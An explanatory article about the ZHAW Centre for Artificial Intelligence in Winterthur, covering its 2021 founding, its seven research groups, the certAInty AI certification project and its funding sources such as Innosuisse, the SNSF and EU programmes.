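# The ZHAW Centre for Artificial Intelligence: founding, research groups and funding

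## How the Centre was founded and how it grew

The ZHAW Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAI) is a machine learning research and teaching unit of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, Switzerland. It does much of its research in projects with companies, and it teaches at every level from the bachelor's degree to continuing education. The Centre opened on 1 April 2021 with about twenty staff. In autumn 2026 it had more than 50 researchers in seven groups, according to its home page, *Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. It becomes the Institute for AI on 1 January 2027.

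### The university it belongs to

A university of applied sciences (*Fachhochschule* in German) prepares students for professional practice and does applied research. Zurich's two large research universities, ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich, do far more basic research and award doctorates, which a Swiss university of applied sciences cannot do on its own. A doctoral student at the Centre therefore needs a second supervisor and a degree from another university. Thilo Stadelmann, the Centre's director, lists three PhD students in his group who are taking their doctorates with Benjamin Grewe, a neuroinformatics professor in Zurich. He also lists a postdoctoral researcher who took his doctorate at the University of Venice.

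The staff also differ, because professors at a university of applied sciences usually have years of industry experience, as the Centre's two founders do. Stadelmann worked for a software company before he came to ZHAW. Mark Cieliebak, who heads the Centre's language research, spent seven years in a large bank and an IT start-up.

ZHAW has more than 14,000 students and about 3,700 staff, according to its 2025 job advertisement *Leiter:in Business Development*. The Centre belongs to the School of Engineering, one of ZHAW's eight departments. The School's research and teaching staff work in 14 institutes and centres.

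### Two lines of descent

The Centre's first staff came from one of the institutes behind the Datalab, ZHAW's data science network. The Datalab did not turn into the CAI and still exists.

The Institute of Applied Information Technology (InIT) and the Institute for Data Analysis and Process Design (IDP), both part of the School of Engineering, founded the Datalab in 2013. They wanted computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians to work together on practical data problems. ZHAW's *Datalab*, the network's web page, calls the Datalab a "virtual organization". Its members are institutes, people from those institutes take part, and a board governs it. ZHAW Impact (2017), the university's magazine, named seven founders, including Gerold Baudinot, the head of InIT; Andreas Ruckstuhl, the deputy head of the IDP; Stadelmann; and Cieliebak.

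The network grew quickly. ZHAW's brochure *Datalab* counted more than 60 researchers from five institutes in September 2016. ZHAW Impact reported more than 70 experts in June 2017, and *Industrial Applied Data Science @ ZHAW* (Stadelmann, 2018) reported about 80 researchers in October 2018. These people held posts at the network's member institutes, so the figures are not early headcounts for the Centre.

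Stadelmann led the Datalab, alongside his job at InIT, until 2018, more than two years before the Centre opened with him as its head. He had joined the institute in February 2013 as a senior lecturer, with a doctorate in computer science from Marburg. According to ZHAW's *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, he became deputy head of InIT's research area for information engineering in 2015 and professor of computer science in 2018. From January 2019 to March 2021 he was also scientific director of ZHAW digital, the university's digitalisation initiative. Cieliebak had been at ZHAW since 2012 and worked at InIT on the automatic analysis of text.

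In 2021 the School of Engineering moved the machine learning specialists out of InIT and into a unit of their own. The staff stayed in the same department of the same university, so *ausgegliedert* (roughly "carved out"), the term in the German announcement (ZHAW, 2021), is more accurate than "spin-off" in the English version, which might suggest a company.

The older bodies continued to operate. Kurt Stockinger, another of the seven Datalab founders, was still supervising doctoral research at InIT after the split. The Datalab now has 12 institutes and centres from four departments as members, and Stadelmann sits on its board. The IDP changed its name to the Institute for Data Science in January 2026. ZHAW lists that institute and InIT among the Centre's frequent partners within the School.

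### The launch

ZHAW (2021) announced the Centre in a media release of 31 March 2021, the day before it opened. The university said it was opening the Centre because its volume of AI research had "increased significantly" over the previous few years and more and more people were seeking its expertise, but gave no figures for either. The release opened with three applications the School had already developed: software for the legal analysis of contracts, a system that reads sheet music, and visual quality control for medical implants.

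Dirk Wilhelm, the School's dean, said that ZHAW had "built the Centre on a solid foundation". *Lessons Learned Today for AI of Tomorrow* (Stadelmann, 2021), a talk to data analysts at the consultancy PwC, supports this with a description of the Centre six months after its start. The language group alone listed completed projects with a total volume of more than CHF 8.5 million, nearly all of which must date from its years at InIT. Other projects continued through the reorganisation, so the Centre already had customers when it opened. One, with the radiotherapy manufacturer Varian, used deep learning to remove blur caused by patients' movements from CT scans; it began in February 2020 and was due to end in May 2022. Another, on recognising food waste in restaurant kitchens, ran from July 2019 to August 2021.

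Its research plan had four key areas:

- Autonomous Learning Systems, which covers software that learns by acting and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning), several such programs working together, and robots;
- Explainable AI, on models whose results people can understand and trust;
- Natural Language Processing, on text, speech and dialogue systems;
- Computer Vision, Perception and Cognition, on recognising patterns in images and other signals.

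The four subjects did not yet each have a research group. In his October talk, Stadelmann presented groups only for computer vision, which he led, and language, which Cieliebak led. The explainability work he showed came from his own group's projects.

Teaching was part of the plan from the start. The Centre would contribute mainly to the degree programmes in computer science and data science, the latter then new, take charge of specialised modules and supervise theses. It would also help with continuing education.

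In the release, Stadelmann's title was head "ad interim". By 1 October 2021 he was presenting himself as director, and his ZHAW profile dates the directorship from April 2021. Greater Zurich Area, the agency that promotes the region to foreign companies, named Stadelmann and Cieliebak as the Centre's initiators, as did the captions on ZHAW's press photographs.

The Centre formally opened on 29 June 2021 with an online ceremony in a virtual reality setting. The programme, ZHAW's *Opening Ceremony* (2021), lists among the speakers Wilhelm, university president Jean-Marc Piveteau, and Morten Irgens of CLAIRE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, with a keynote on Europe's position in AI. New premises were due to be ready that autumn.

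### Why a separate centre

ZHAW said it created the Centre to make AI more visible by giving the field its own position within the university. It could instead have left the twenty people where they were or given the Datalab a larger role. Stadelmann added that the new position "makes it easy for potential project partners to connect with us". Before April 2021, a company with a machine learning problem had to find the right people inside InIT, which covered all of applied information technology, or approach a network of institutes from several departments. Afterwards, it could contact a single centre with AI in its name.

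The set-up also lets the Centre advertise jobs under its own name, set up a new group when a subject warrants it and plan its teaching around its own field, advantages that ZHAW did not mention. A virtual organisation has almost no staff of its own and depends on the time that its member institutes let their people spend on it. A group inside an institute has posts, but competes for new ones with the institute's other groups. The growth after 2021 would have been harder to arrange inside InIT, though perhaps not impossible.

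Separation also adds costs, for which ZHAW has published no figure. Its staff list, *People at the CAI*, gives some idea of them, with entries for a director, an office administration and seven heads of research groups. Some of this is overhead that a group inside InIT would have shared with other groups. The Centre also needs rooms and computing equipment.

A less visible drawback is that the Centre overlaps with several other institutes, since nearly every institute in an engineering school can use machine learning. The Institute for Data Science is the obvious case. *Creating value from data*, ZHAW's announcement of that institute's new name, lists AI and machine learning among its fields of application, so an outsider could reasonably wonder which of the two to call. The School has at times linked the Centre with other institutes through shared posts. The 2025 job advertisement was for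 a head of business development in responsible AI, a post shared by the IDP and the Centre. Joint projects create similar links on a smaller scale. The CT project with Varian involved about eight ZHAW researchers, some from the Centre and some from the Institute of Applied Mathematics and Physics, who modelled the physics of the patient's motion.

For anyone who wants to set up a similar centre, the order of events matters more than how the centre is organised. The two founders had worked at ZHAW for eight years or more before the School gave them a centre, and they brought staff, ongoing contracts and teaching duties to it. The Centre's record is therefore little guide to what would happen if a university created the unit first and then looked for people.

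### From twenty staff to more than fifty researchers

ZHAW has published two usable figures for the Centre's size, five and a half years apart, and they count slightly different things.

On 1 April 2021 the Centre had "a staff of twenty" according to the English release, and "rund 20 Mitarbeitenden" (around twenty employees) according to the German one. This rounded figure covers all employees, presumably including administrative staff. In autumn 2026 ZHAW reported "more than 50" researchers in seven groups, and said that more than 40 master's and PhD students usually study at the Centre. Adding the two 2026 figures may count some people twice, because doctoral students at such centres often hold research posts and ZHAW does not say whether the researcher figure includes them. Neither year's staff figure is in full-time equivalents, and part-time work is common at Swiss universities, so the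 number of full-time posts is probably lower in both years.

With those reservations, the Centre has grown to about two and a half times its original size, which would be about 18 percent a year if the figures were strictly comparable.

The period in between is harder to trace, because the announcements of the Centre's annual research reports mention growth without measuring it. For 2022, ZHAW's *CAI releases 2022 Research Report* says only that the Centre had "grown in personnel". The fourth report, on 2024 and the first months of 2025, needed two volumes, according to ZHAW's *CAI presents Readings in AI 2024/25*, and the fifth ran to three. The length of the reports is a poor measure of staff numbers, since at least the 2022 edition reprinted the Centre's papers in full and would have grown with the number of publications even if no one had joined.

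The Centre grew partly because experienced researchers left a large group to build new ones around narrower subjects. Two of its seven current groups are led by former members of Stadelmann's own team, both of whom joined when the team was still part of InIT. Frank-Peter Schilling was a senior scientist there from 2018 to 2022 and now leads Intelligent Vision Systems. He later also became deputy head of the Centre. Ricardo Chavarriaga was a senior researcher in the team from 2019 to 2023 and now leads Responsible AI Innovation.

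Money from outside the regular budget also helped the Centre grow, in one case through an endowed professorship for industrial AI, a chair that an outside donor pays for over a set period. The newest group, Embodied Mobile Agents, started in 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, according to ZHAW's *CAI presents Readings in AI 2025/26*.

### The change to an institute

ZHAW states on the Centre's home page that from 1 January 2027 the Centre "will be run as the Institute for AI". It has not said publicly who took the decision or why, or whether the budget, the number of posts or the leadership will change as a result. Stadelmann was still director in autumn 2026, and ZHAW has announced no successor.

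The change to an institute may be mostly one of title. The School of Engineering counts its 14 "institutes and centres" together, apparently as units of similar standing, and the Centre already has the director, research groups, staff and share in the degree programmes that one would expect of an institute. The change may also give the Centre a firmer place in the School's budget.

The nearest precedent is the renaming of the IDP a year earlier. The University of Applied Sciences Council, which sits above the university's own management, approved the new name, and the institute's head, Nikola Pascher, said that it would strengthen "visibility, relevance, and appeal". ZHAW described the renaming as part of a wider reorientation of the institute. The same council may well have approved the Centre's new name, and visibility was also the argument for creating the Centre. But the IDP was already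 an institute, so its renaming doesn't show what a centre gains by becoming an institute. Partners whose projects run past the end of 2026 would do well to ask the Centre whether their agreements need any changes other than the new name.

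## The seven research groups and who leads them

The Centre added five groups to its original two between about 2022 and autumn 2025.

| Group | Head | Started | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Perception and Cognition | Thilo Stadelmann | 2021, from InIT | Patterns in images, sound and other signals |
| Language AI | Mark Cieliebak | 2021, from InIT | Speech and text, especially Swiss German |
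| Intelligent Vision Systems | Frank-Peter Schilling | about 2022 | Image analysis; running AI systems in production |
| Explainable AI | Jasmina Bogojeska | September 2022 | Models whose results people can follow, mainly in health |
| Industrial AI | Alisa Rupenyan | September 2023 | Control and optimisation of manufacturing |
| Responsible AI Innovation | Ricardo Chavarriaga | September 2023 | Ethics, governance and certification |
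| Embodied Mobile Agents | Jorge Peña Queralta | autumn 2025 | Robots that move around and learn |

Some entries are less certain than others. The date for Intelligent Vision Systems is the year Schilling left Stadelmann's group, and the date for Explainable AI is the month Bogojeska became its head. The latest confirmation that Rupenyan and Chavarriaga lead their groups dates from 2025. The job title is blank in Peña Queralta's staff profile, ZHAW's *Dr. Jorge Pena Queralta*, but he leads all four projects the robotics group lists.

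Two groups have also changed their names. Stadelmann's used to be called Computer Vision, Perception and Cognition, the name given in his Applied ML Days conference biography, *Thilo Stadelmann*. Cieliebak's was called the Natural Language Processing group until 2026, and ZHAW still uses that name in its staff list.

### Where the heads came from

Schilling and Chavarriaga built their groups out of Stadelmann's, while Bogojeska, Rupenyan and Peña Queralta came from outside ZHAW. Bogojeska spent nine years at IBM Research in Zurich and most of 2022 at the drug company Roche, according to ZHAW's *Prof. Dr. Jasmina Bogojeska*. She became a professor in 2024. Rupenyan led a research group at inspire, ETH Zurich's partner for bringing production technology into industry. Peña Queralta earned his doctorate in Turku, Finland, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH and was then chief technology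 officer of the company DAAV until February 2025.

Two of these appointments filled gaps in the 2021 research plan. Bogojeska took charge of an explainable AI group 17 months after the Centre opened, and the appointment for reinforcement learning and robotics came about four and a half years after the opening. Industrial AI, which was not a key area in 2021, was added with the endowed professorship funded by the Rieter Group and the Johann Jacob Rieter Foundation. ZHAW's *New endowed professorship for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* announced a separate research group for it. The Centre's present structure therefore partly reflects a donor's interests as well as its own plan.

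A group that splits off from another starts with existing projects. According to ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation Group*, Stadelmann's group did this research until September 2023, and the new group took over projects that were already running. A leader from outside brings expertise that the Centre lacks but may have to start with short projects. The robotics group's first three projects lasted three to seven months each, and its first two-year project began in April 2026.

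### What the groups work on

Stadelmann's Machine Perception and Cognition group develops deep learning methods for recognising patterns. Companies and hospitals rarely have enough labelled data, meaning examples that a person has marked with the right answer, so much of the group's work is on learning from fewer labels. With the cantonal hospital in Aarau, it trained a model to find and identify vertebrae in 3D CT scans. Stadelmann reports that in 2022 the model matched the best methods trained on full labels while using about 20 times fewer labels. An earlier system, which divides newspaper pages into articles, learned from 5,500 images, fewer than 500 of them fully labelled. The group is now working on a general model for reading documents. It also does more basic, brain-inspired research on how a program can learn to predict the effects of its own actions.

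Schilling's Intelligent Vision Systems group also analyses images, but it has a particular interest in generative models and machine learning operations (MLOps). MLOps is the engineering that keeps a finished AI system working, which includes recording every version of the data and the model, testing each change automatically and monitoring the system in use. The group has long worked on cone-beam CT, the type of scan in the Varian project. As that project ended in May 2022, the group began AC3T, which aimed to get better images from low-dose scans and ran until February 2025. In 2026 Schilling and nine co-authors published MInDI-3D, a deep learning method for scans with only a few X-ray views. ZHAW's *Intelligent Vision Systems* also lists a six-month study, due to end in December 2026, of possible uses for AI computers aboard satellites.

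Cieliebak's Language AI group works on speech recognition, chatbots, text analysis and the evaluation of large language models. The group focuses particularly on Swiss German, according to ZHAW's *Language AI*. In June 2026 the group started SpeeDi, a three-year project on the Swiss German of people with speech disorders, which could lead to chatbots for children in speech therapy or diagnostic tools for patients with Parkinson's disease.

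The group also studies how to measure the quality of language systems. Developers often rate translation programs with an automatic metric, which they trust if its scores rise and fall with human judgements. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2025), von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak argue that a metric should also treat all competing systems alike, and they propose a way to check whether it does.

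Bogojeska's Explainable AI group often works with several kinds of data at once, and health is its main field of application. It took part in a project that analysed patient records to monitor injuries among children and adolescents. The project ended in November 2025, and the team published a feasibility study in 2026. Outside health, the group works on explaining the alarms of software that detects network intrusions. It also belongs to ARMADA, a doctoral network that is to train 15 researchers in conversational AI by February 2029, according to ZHAW's *Explainable AI*.

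Rupenyan's Industrial AI group uses machine learning to control and tune production processes. These are hard to model from data alone because machines, parts and surroundings vary and sensors miss some of what matters. The group therefore combines neural networks with engineers' existing knowledge, expressed as logical rules or graphs of how things are connected, an approach known as neuro-symbolic AI. ZHAW's *Rieter Endowed Professorship for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* lists papers from 2024 on 3D printing with force control and on tuning the control of centrifugal compressors. Both are closer to classical control engineering than to most of the Centre's other work.

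Chavarriaga's Responsible AI Innovation group studies the internal rules, technical standards, certification and ways of dealing with ethical objections that organisations need besides a working model. Chavarriaga is a neuroscientist by training, and the group also works on the governance of neurotechnology and on rules for sharing brain data internationally. In AI4REALNET, a project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, it works with partners on AI that supports human operators. Chavarriaga lists a conceptual framework for AI-based decision systems in such infrastructure among his 2025 publications.

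Peña Queralta's Embodied Mobile Agents group works with four-legged robots, humanoids and mobile robots with arms. It trains them by reinforcement learning, partly in simulation, and develops vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. In 2025 Peña Queralta and colleagues published a paper on robots that learn in simulation to find their way among moving obstacles. The group's longest project so far, CareBot, covers robots for assistance and healthcare and runs until March 2028, according to ZHAW's *Embodied Mobile Agents Group*.

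### Four research topics and some likely mix-ups

ZHAW also sorts the Centre's research into four topics, and most groups work on more than one:

- Foundations of AI & Machine Learning, on methods for building, training and running learning systems;
- Generative & Multimodal AI, on models that interpret or produce text, images and sensor data;
- Physical & Agentic AI, on robots, industrial automation and software agents that act on their own;
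- Trustworthy & Responsible AI, on how to develop, test and govern AI.

Stadelmann's group probably contributes most to the foundations. Language AI and Intelligent Vision Systems fit best under generative AI, and the robotics and industrial groups under physical AI. Trustworthy AI involves the most groups. Explainable AI, Responsible AI Innovation and Intelligent Vision Systems all work on it, and Stadelmann's group has studied bias in face recognition.

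The topics help show what the Centre does as a whole but are less useful for deciding whom to contact. The groups' lists of services do not help much either, because they describe nearly the same talks and training, consultancy, and research projects in nearly the same words.

A company with an image-processing problem could reasonably approach either Stadelmann or Schilling, since both have worked on medical scans and industrial quality control. Stadelmann's group is the more natural choice for documents, sound or data with very few labels, and Schilling's for image generation or systems that must run reliably in production. For detecting faults in a factory, Stadelmann's group has relevant experience from spotting anomalies in plastic injection moulding, while Rupenyan works on adjusting the process itself. ARMADA, which concerns querying databases in ordinary language, is a project of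 the Explainable AI group rather than Language AI.

"Trustworthy AI" is the hardest topic to match to one group, because three groups cover parts of it. A hospital that wants a model's diagnoses explained would go to Bogojeska, one that has to set up rules for using AI would go to Chavarriaga, and one that wants technical tests of an existing model would go to Schilling's group. ZHAW also lists SCRAI, a "think-and-do tank" for responsible AI, among the projects of Schilling's vision group, although its name suggests it would belong to Chavarriaga's.

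Contacting the wrong group first may not matter much, because the groups share projects. Bogojeska's and Schilling's groups both help track antimicrobial resistance in animals and food. Stadelmann, Bogojeska and Chavarriaga were co-authors on a 2026 paper about LINA, a test facility for drones and other autonomous systems.

### certAInty: from legal requirement to test

The best-documented joint project is certAInty, a scheme for assessing and certifying AI systems. According to ZHAW's *certAInty*, it ran from November 2022 to December 2024 with a budget of CHF 753,657. The innovation agency Innosuisse co-financed it. The partners were the Centre, the School's Institute of Applied Mathematics and Physics, and CertX, a certification company in Fribourg. Chavarriaga led the project, with Joanna Weng of the mathematics and physics institute and Arman Iranfar of CertX as co-leads. Schilling and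 Stadelmann were also on the team.

The project dealt with a practical gap in regulation. A law can require an AI system to be robust without specifying which test an engineer should run or what result would be good enough. Technical standards often don't specify this either.

The team began with 38 documents. These included standards, guidelines and EU legislation, according to the fuller account by Forster, Schilling and colleagues in *AI Assessment in Practice*, although *certAInty*, a conference poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues (2025), describes them all as standards. The team derived objectives from these documents, which state what an applicant for a certificate should do. Criteria and metrics make each objective specific enough to check. The means of compliance set out what the applicant must provide, which may be a working process, a document or the result of a technical test.

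One objective is that the applicant should define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, justifies the choice, and states the results it expects on the training, validation and test data. The applicant also makes the first assessment of the system's risk, and the certifier checks that assessment.

The version of the scheme that Forster and colleagues describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, while safety has only two objectives and six means. The team identified 95 methods and more than 55 metrics for the technical tests, and tried out 50 of the methods and 35 of the metrics.

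In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (2024), Denzel, Brunner and colleagues use the example of a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They trained it on a public collection of 25,331 images. For transparency, they chose a method that marks which parts of a photograph counted for or against a diagnosis of cancer, because the doctor using the model needs to understand individual results. For reliability, they defined the conditions in which the model should work, including ranges of camera noise and lighting. They then simulated disturbances within those ranges, 1,000 times per image at each level, and measured the results.

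| Simulated disturbance | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker noise | 71.3% | ±13 points | 0.10 |
| Stronger noise | 69.7% | ±21 points | 0.16 |
| Smaller change in brightness | 72.6% | ±7 points | 0.09 |
| Larger change in brightness | 71.1% | ±15 points | 0.14 |
| Both, weaker | 69.1% | ±29 points | 0.18 |
| Both, stronger | 67.5% | ±35 points | 0.21 |

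Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. From the mildest test to the harshest, this error more than doubles and the interval becomes five times as wide, even though mean accuracy falls by only about five points. A doctor would therefore have much less reason to rely on the model in poor conditions. The example doesn't show whether the model would pass, because the applicant has to set the performance goals and Denzel and colleagues set none.

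The team also tried the scheme on software that detects construction vehicles in camera images. ZHAW reports that they tested the software's reliability under different weather conditions and image distortions. Neither ZHAW nor Forster and colleagues give figures for this trial, so it shows that the team could apply the scheme to a second, quite different system, but not how well the software performed.

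An assessment of this kind can show that a system reaches a stated level of performance under stated conditions and that its developers have documented their choices, but it can't show much about conditions nobody listed. If the developers of the vehicle detector left out snow, a good result would be no evidence that it works in snow. Retraining the model can also make the result out of date, so the team built an MLOps system that repeats the tests whenever the code or data change.

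The scheme also has gaps. Forster and colleagues had yet to add data governance, fairness and privacy, and they note that researchers have no generally accepted metrics for fairness. They also expect large language models to need new requirements and tests, a serious limitation now that so many products use these models. They still call the scheme a "complete operational framework". In a poster from Graz, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger (2025) concluded that no complete and practical certification pipeline existed. Their view is more convincing, given the gaps that the certAInty team itself lists.

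### What EU law requires, and from when

ZHAW promoted certAInty partly as preparation for the EU's AI Act, which also applies to Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU. ZHAW's *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems* says the EU will require certification in areas such as transport and medicine from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed these duties. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software in the eight sensitive areas that the Act lists, start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also says the Act takes full effect in 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since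 2 August 2026.

The postponement leaves most of the Act's substance in place. Raposo (2026), who criticises the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. So some customers will probably come to the Centre and CertX later rather than stay away.

ZHAW's reference to "mandatory certification for high-risk AI systems" is also too broad. In 2024, Denzel and colleagues more carefully wrote that certain systems would need a third-party assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. The main exception is biometric identification and similar uses, for which a provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which for many medical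 devices already involves an outside assessor. The skin-lesion model would most likely need one if a company sold it for diagnosis.

Where the law requires an outside assessor, that assessor must be a "notified body", an organisation that a public authority has designated for the task. A certAInty assessment by a company without that status can help a provider prepare, but does not replace the official procedure.

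CertX now bases its assessment services on the scheme. ZHAW has also trained assessors for a different scheme, IEEE CertifAIEd. It ran the course with the standards association of the engineering organisation IEEE and first offered it in May 2025. CertifAIEd assesses the ethics of AI systems, including bias and privacy, which certAInty did not yet cover. Schilling is one of CertifAIEd's lead assessors. SCRAI, the think-and-do tank, started in April 2025 to help organisations use AI legally and in line with society's values, and is due to run until December 2029.

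## How staff and projects are paid for

ZHAW's basic budget pays for teaching, which the Centre's professors and lecturers do alongside their research. The research depends largely on third-party funding, which researchers have to win from outside sources for each project. Neither the Centre's home page nor ZHAW's announcement of the latest annual report, *Readings in AI 2025/26*, gives a total budget or the third-party share. The best evidence is in the funding bodies' rules, the budgets of individual projects and a list of projects from 2021.

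### Who works there

Stadelmann's website lists twelve people in his group: himself, a senior researcher who is deputy head, a postdoctoral researcher, three doctoral students, five master's students and Hella Bolck. Bolck trained as a cancer biologist and coordinates complex projects, which is a job in itself when a group has several grants with different rules. Eight of the twelve are students, though the mix may differ in other groups.

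Some people combine these roles. Raphael Emberger was a research assistant in the group from 2021 to 2024 and was also a master's student towards the end of that time. The Centre also has associated faculty members, who presumably have their main posts elsewhere. ZHAW introduced them in the 2022 research report.

Doctoral students have a second supervisor at the partner university that awards their degree. For Stadelmann's current students, this is the University of Zurich. Waqar Ali and Ismail Elezi took their doctorates with Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where the partner was the pattern recognition specialist Marcello Pelillo. Others had partner universities in Lugano and Ulm. The Ulm student, Mohammadreza Amirian, also won money from a European fund for exchanges between AI laboratories, according to ZHAW's *TAILOR Scholarship for Mohammadreza Amirian*.

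Under this arrangement, the Centre can take on a doctoral student only if a professor elsewhere agrees. In return, it gets a link to more basic research. Pascal Sager, one of the three current students, and his Zurich supervisor co-wrote a 2025 paper that few companies would have commissioned. It is about the mathematical structure of self-attention, the central mechanism in large language models.

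### Innosuisse

Innosuisse supports projects that a research institution carries out with an "implementation partner". The partner is usually a company, but can also be a public authority or a non-profit organisation, and must create value in Switzerland.

Under the current rules, set out in Innosuisse's *innovation project with implementation partner*, the partner's own costs make up 40 to 60 percent of the total project costs. The partner must also pay at least 5 percent of the total in cash towards the researchers' expenses. In a CHF 800,000 project, the partner's own costs would be CHF 320,000 to 480,000, and it would pay the researchers at least CHF 40,000.

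Innosuisse's grant goes to the researchers, not to the company's own engineers. The federal research act, as printed on droit-bilingue.ch, limits the grant to the researchers' direct project costs, with an exception for some international projects. Innosuisse's *Implementing provisions for innovation projects* lists salaries, materials and a possible contribution to overhead.

The rules were less flexible before the changes described in USI's *More flexibility for Innosuisse innovation projects* (2022). Innosuisse and the company had to split the costs equally, and the company's cash payment was 10 percent of Innosuisse's grant. With an equal split, that equals 5 percent of the total cost, so the cash rule changed less than it seems.

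Two independent experts assess each application for novelty, method, sustainability, value to the Swiss economy or society, and the partners' expertise. A decision usually takes six to eight weeks. The partners have until three months after the project starts to agree on who owns the results and who may use them, but Innosuisse advises them to settle this in principle before they apply. Projects usually last 6 to 36 months, according to slides by Innosuisse (2024).

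This route suits a company that has a product in mind and staff who can spend time on it. A small firm that is less sure of its idea can apply for an innovation cheque, a voucher for a preliminary study. Innosuisse's *Projects by researchers* describes a separate scheme for researchers with a risky idea and no partner company.

DIR3CT, the Varian project on CT scans, had a total volume of CHF 1.13 million, according to Stadelmann. If the old equal split applied, roughly CHF 565,000 of that paid for ZHAW's work over 28 months, or about CHF 20,000 a month. That would not cover full-time Swiss salaries for the eight or so researchers from two institutes, so most of them must have had other work as well.

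Later Innosuisse projects include certAInty and DISTRAL. In DISTRAL, the Centre worked with the Kistler Group on software that sorts out defective plastic parts during production, according to ZHAW's *New projects aim at enabling the practical adoption of trustworthy AI*. In 2026 the Centre began its first Innosuisse project with a humanoid robot, according to ZHAW's *News Datalab*.

### The SNSF and BRIDGE

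The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) funds research that mainly produces knowledge, and it doesn't require a company to share the costs. In the SNSF project VirtualKids, the language group worked with another university of applied sciences, in Lucerne, to simulate children in police interviews.

The SNSF and Innosuisse have jointly run BRIDGE since 2017 to fund work that falls between their usual areas. Its larger scheme, Discovery, is for experienced researchers who want to develop the practical potential of their findings. In 2024 it funded 13 projects, 14 percent of the applications, with a total of CHF 20.9 million, or about CHF 1.6 million per project, according to SNSF's *Innovative research*. The success rate was about the same in the scheme's second round, when 12 of 87 proposals were funded, as SNSF's *From chocolate printing to fish-farming* reported.

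Alisa Rupenyan, who heads the Industrial AI group, won a Bridge Discovery grant for robotic 3D printing with John Lygeros of ETH Zurich and Efe Balta of inspire, her former employer. The three share CHF 2 million over four years, according to ZHAW's *4-year SNF-Innosuisse funded Bridge Discovery grant for Robotic 3D Printing*. ZHAW's project page, *Robotic 3D printing toolkit (R3PT)*, lists a budget of CHF 836,596, presumably the Centre's share.

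Most 3D printers follow a fixed program and do not measure what they are producing, so the results vary. The team is developing a print head with sensors, and software that corrects the process while it runs. The Centre is responsible for the robotics, getting the new technology to work on industrial robot arms. None of the project's partners is a manufacturer. The project started in June 2025 and should run until about mid-2029, a year longer than the usual maximum for an Innosuisse project.

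### EU programmes

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, mostly funds joint applications from institutions and companies in several countries. Companies can receive grants themselves, unlike in an ordinary Innosuisse project. The programme suits problems that no single country or company would tackle, and partners who can accept a lot of coordination.

AI4REALNET, a project on AI for the people who run electricity grids, railways and air traffic, is of this type. ZHAW's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation (AI4REALNET)* lists 16 partners besides ZHAW, including the Swiss Federal Railways and the grid operators TenneT and RTE. The team plans to test its methods in six use cases from industry. The page gives a budget of EUR 6.18 million, which must cover the whole consortium. An equal share would be about EUR 364,000 per partner, and the Centre shares ZHAW's part with the Institute for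 Data Science. The project began in October 2023 and runs until March 2027, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*, a page by FHNW, another Swiss partner.

Switzerland was outside Horizon Europe when AI4REALNET began, so the federal State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) funds the project's Swiss partners, as it does Swiss participants in other projects from the 2021 to 2024 calls. This funding will continue until the projects end, subject to parliament's budget decisions, according to SERI's *Horizon package 2021–2027*.

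Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on 10 November 2025 that made Switzerland an associated country from 1 January 2025. Under newer calls, Swiss institutions can again receive EU money directly and lead projects. SERI's *Status update* (2025) confirmed that they also have full access to the 2026–2027 calls on AI, a field that the EU treats as strategic.

The agreement is part of a package of Swiss–EU treaties that Switzerland has not yet ratified. The European Parliament approved the package on 25 November 2026 by 584 votes to 13, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament has approved it with amendments, the lower house was due to take it up in its winter session, and a referendum is very likely. A "no" vote could put Swiss participation in later EU programmes in doubt.

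Swiss researchers also worry that their high salaries make them unattractive partners. Euresearch (2026), the Swiss advisory service for EU research funding, calls the fear "unfounded" and says high salaries have never counted as a weak point in an evaluation. It has an interest in saying so because its job is to get Swiss researchers into EU projects, but it also knows the process well.

### DIZH

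The Digitalization Initiative of the Zurich Universities (DIZH) is open to researchers at ZHAW, the University of Zurich, the Zurich University of the Arts and the Zurich University of Teacher Education. It suits projects that combine several disciplines and have a public use.

In the fifth call, DIZH funded 12 of 90 applications, and the Centre takes part in four of the 12, according to ZHAW's *CAI wins 4 projects in one day*:

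- DiSpLA, an app that analyses Swiss German speech for clinics treating people with dementia and children with speech disorders;
- Chat4All, a digital learning assistant that adapts to how a pupil or student learns;
- SAGE, voiceprints to help Zurich's forensic institute and public prosecutors with cases such as telephone fraud;
- Fake or real?, a study of whether brain signals distinguish real voices from artificial ones.

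A third of the winning projects is a strong result for one centre. But ZHAW doesn't say how many applications the Centre joined, so the Centre's success rate could be close to the overall 13 percent or well above it. Three of the four projects are about speech, which the Centre's researchers had worked on since before it opened.

DIZH has also paid for infrastructure such as LINA, a test facility for drones and robots. The project has more than 35 practice partners. ZHAW doesn't say what practice partners have to contribute, so a company would need to ask before joining an application.

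### Companies and donors

A company can also pay the Centre directly. It then bears the full cost, but it needs no outside approval and negotiates secrecy and ownership only with ZHAW. This suits short, well-defined jobs. The hearing-aid maker Sonova, for example, paid CHF 50,000 for a speech recognition app. The Centre asks companies to bring problems that have no solution in the research literature or on the market, and it also offers "innovation sprints" to work out what a company needs.

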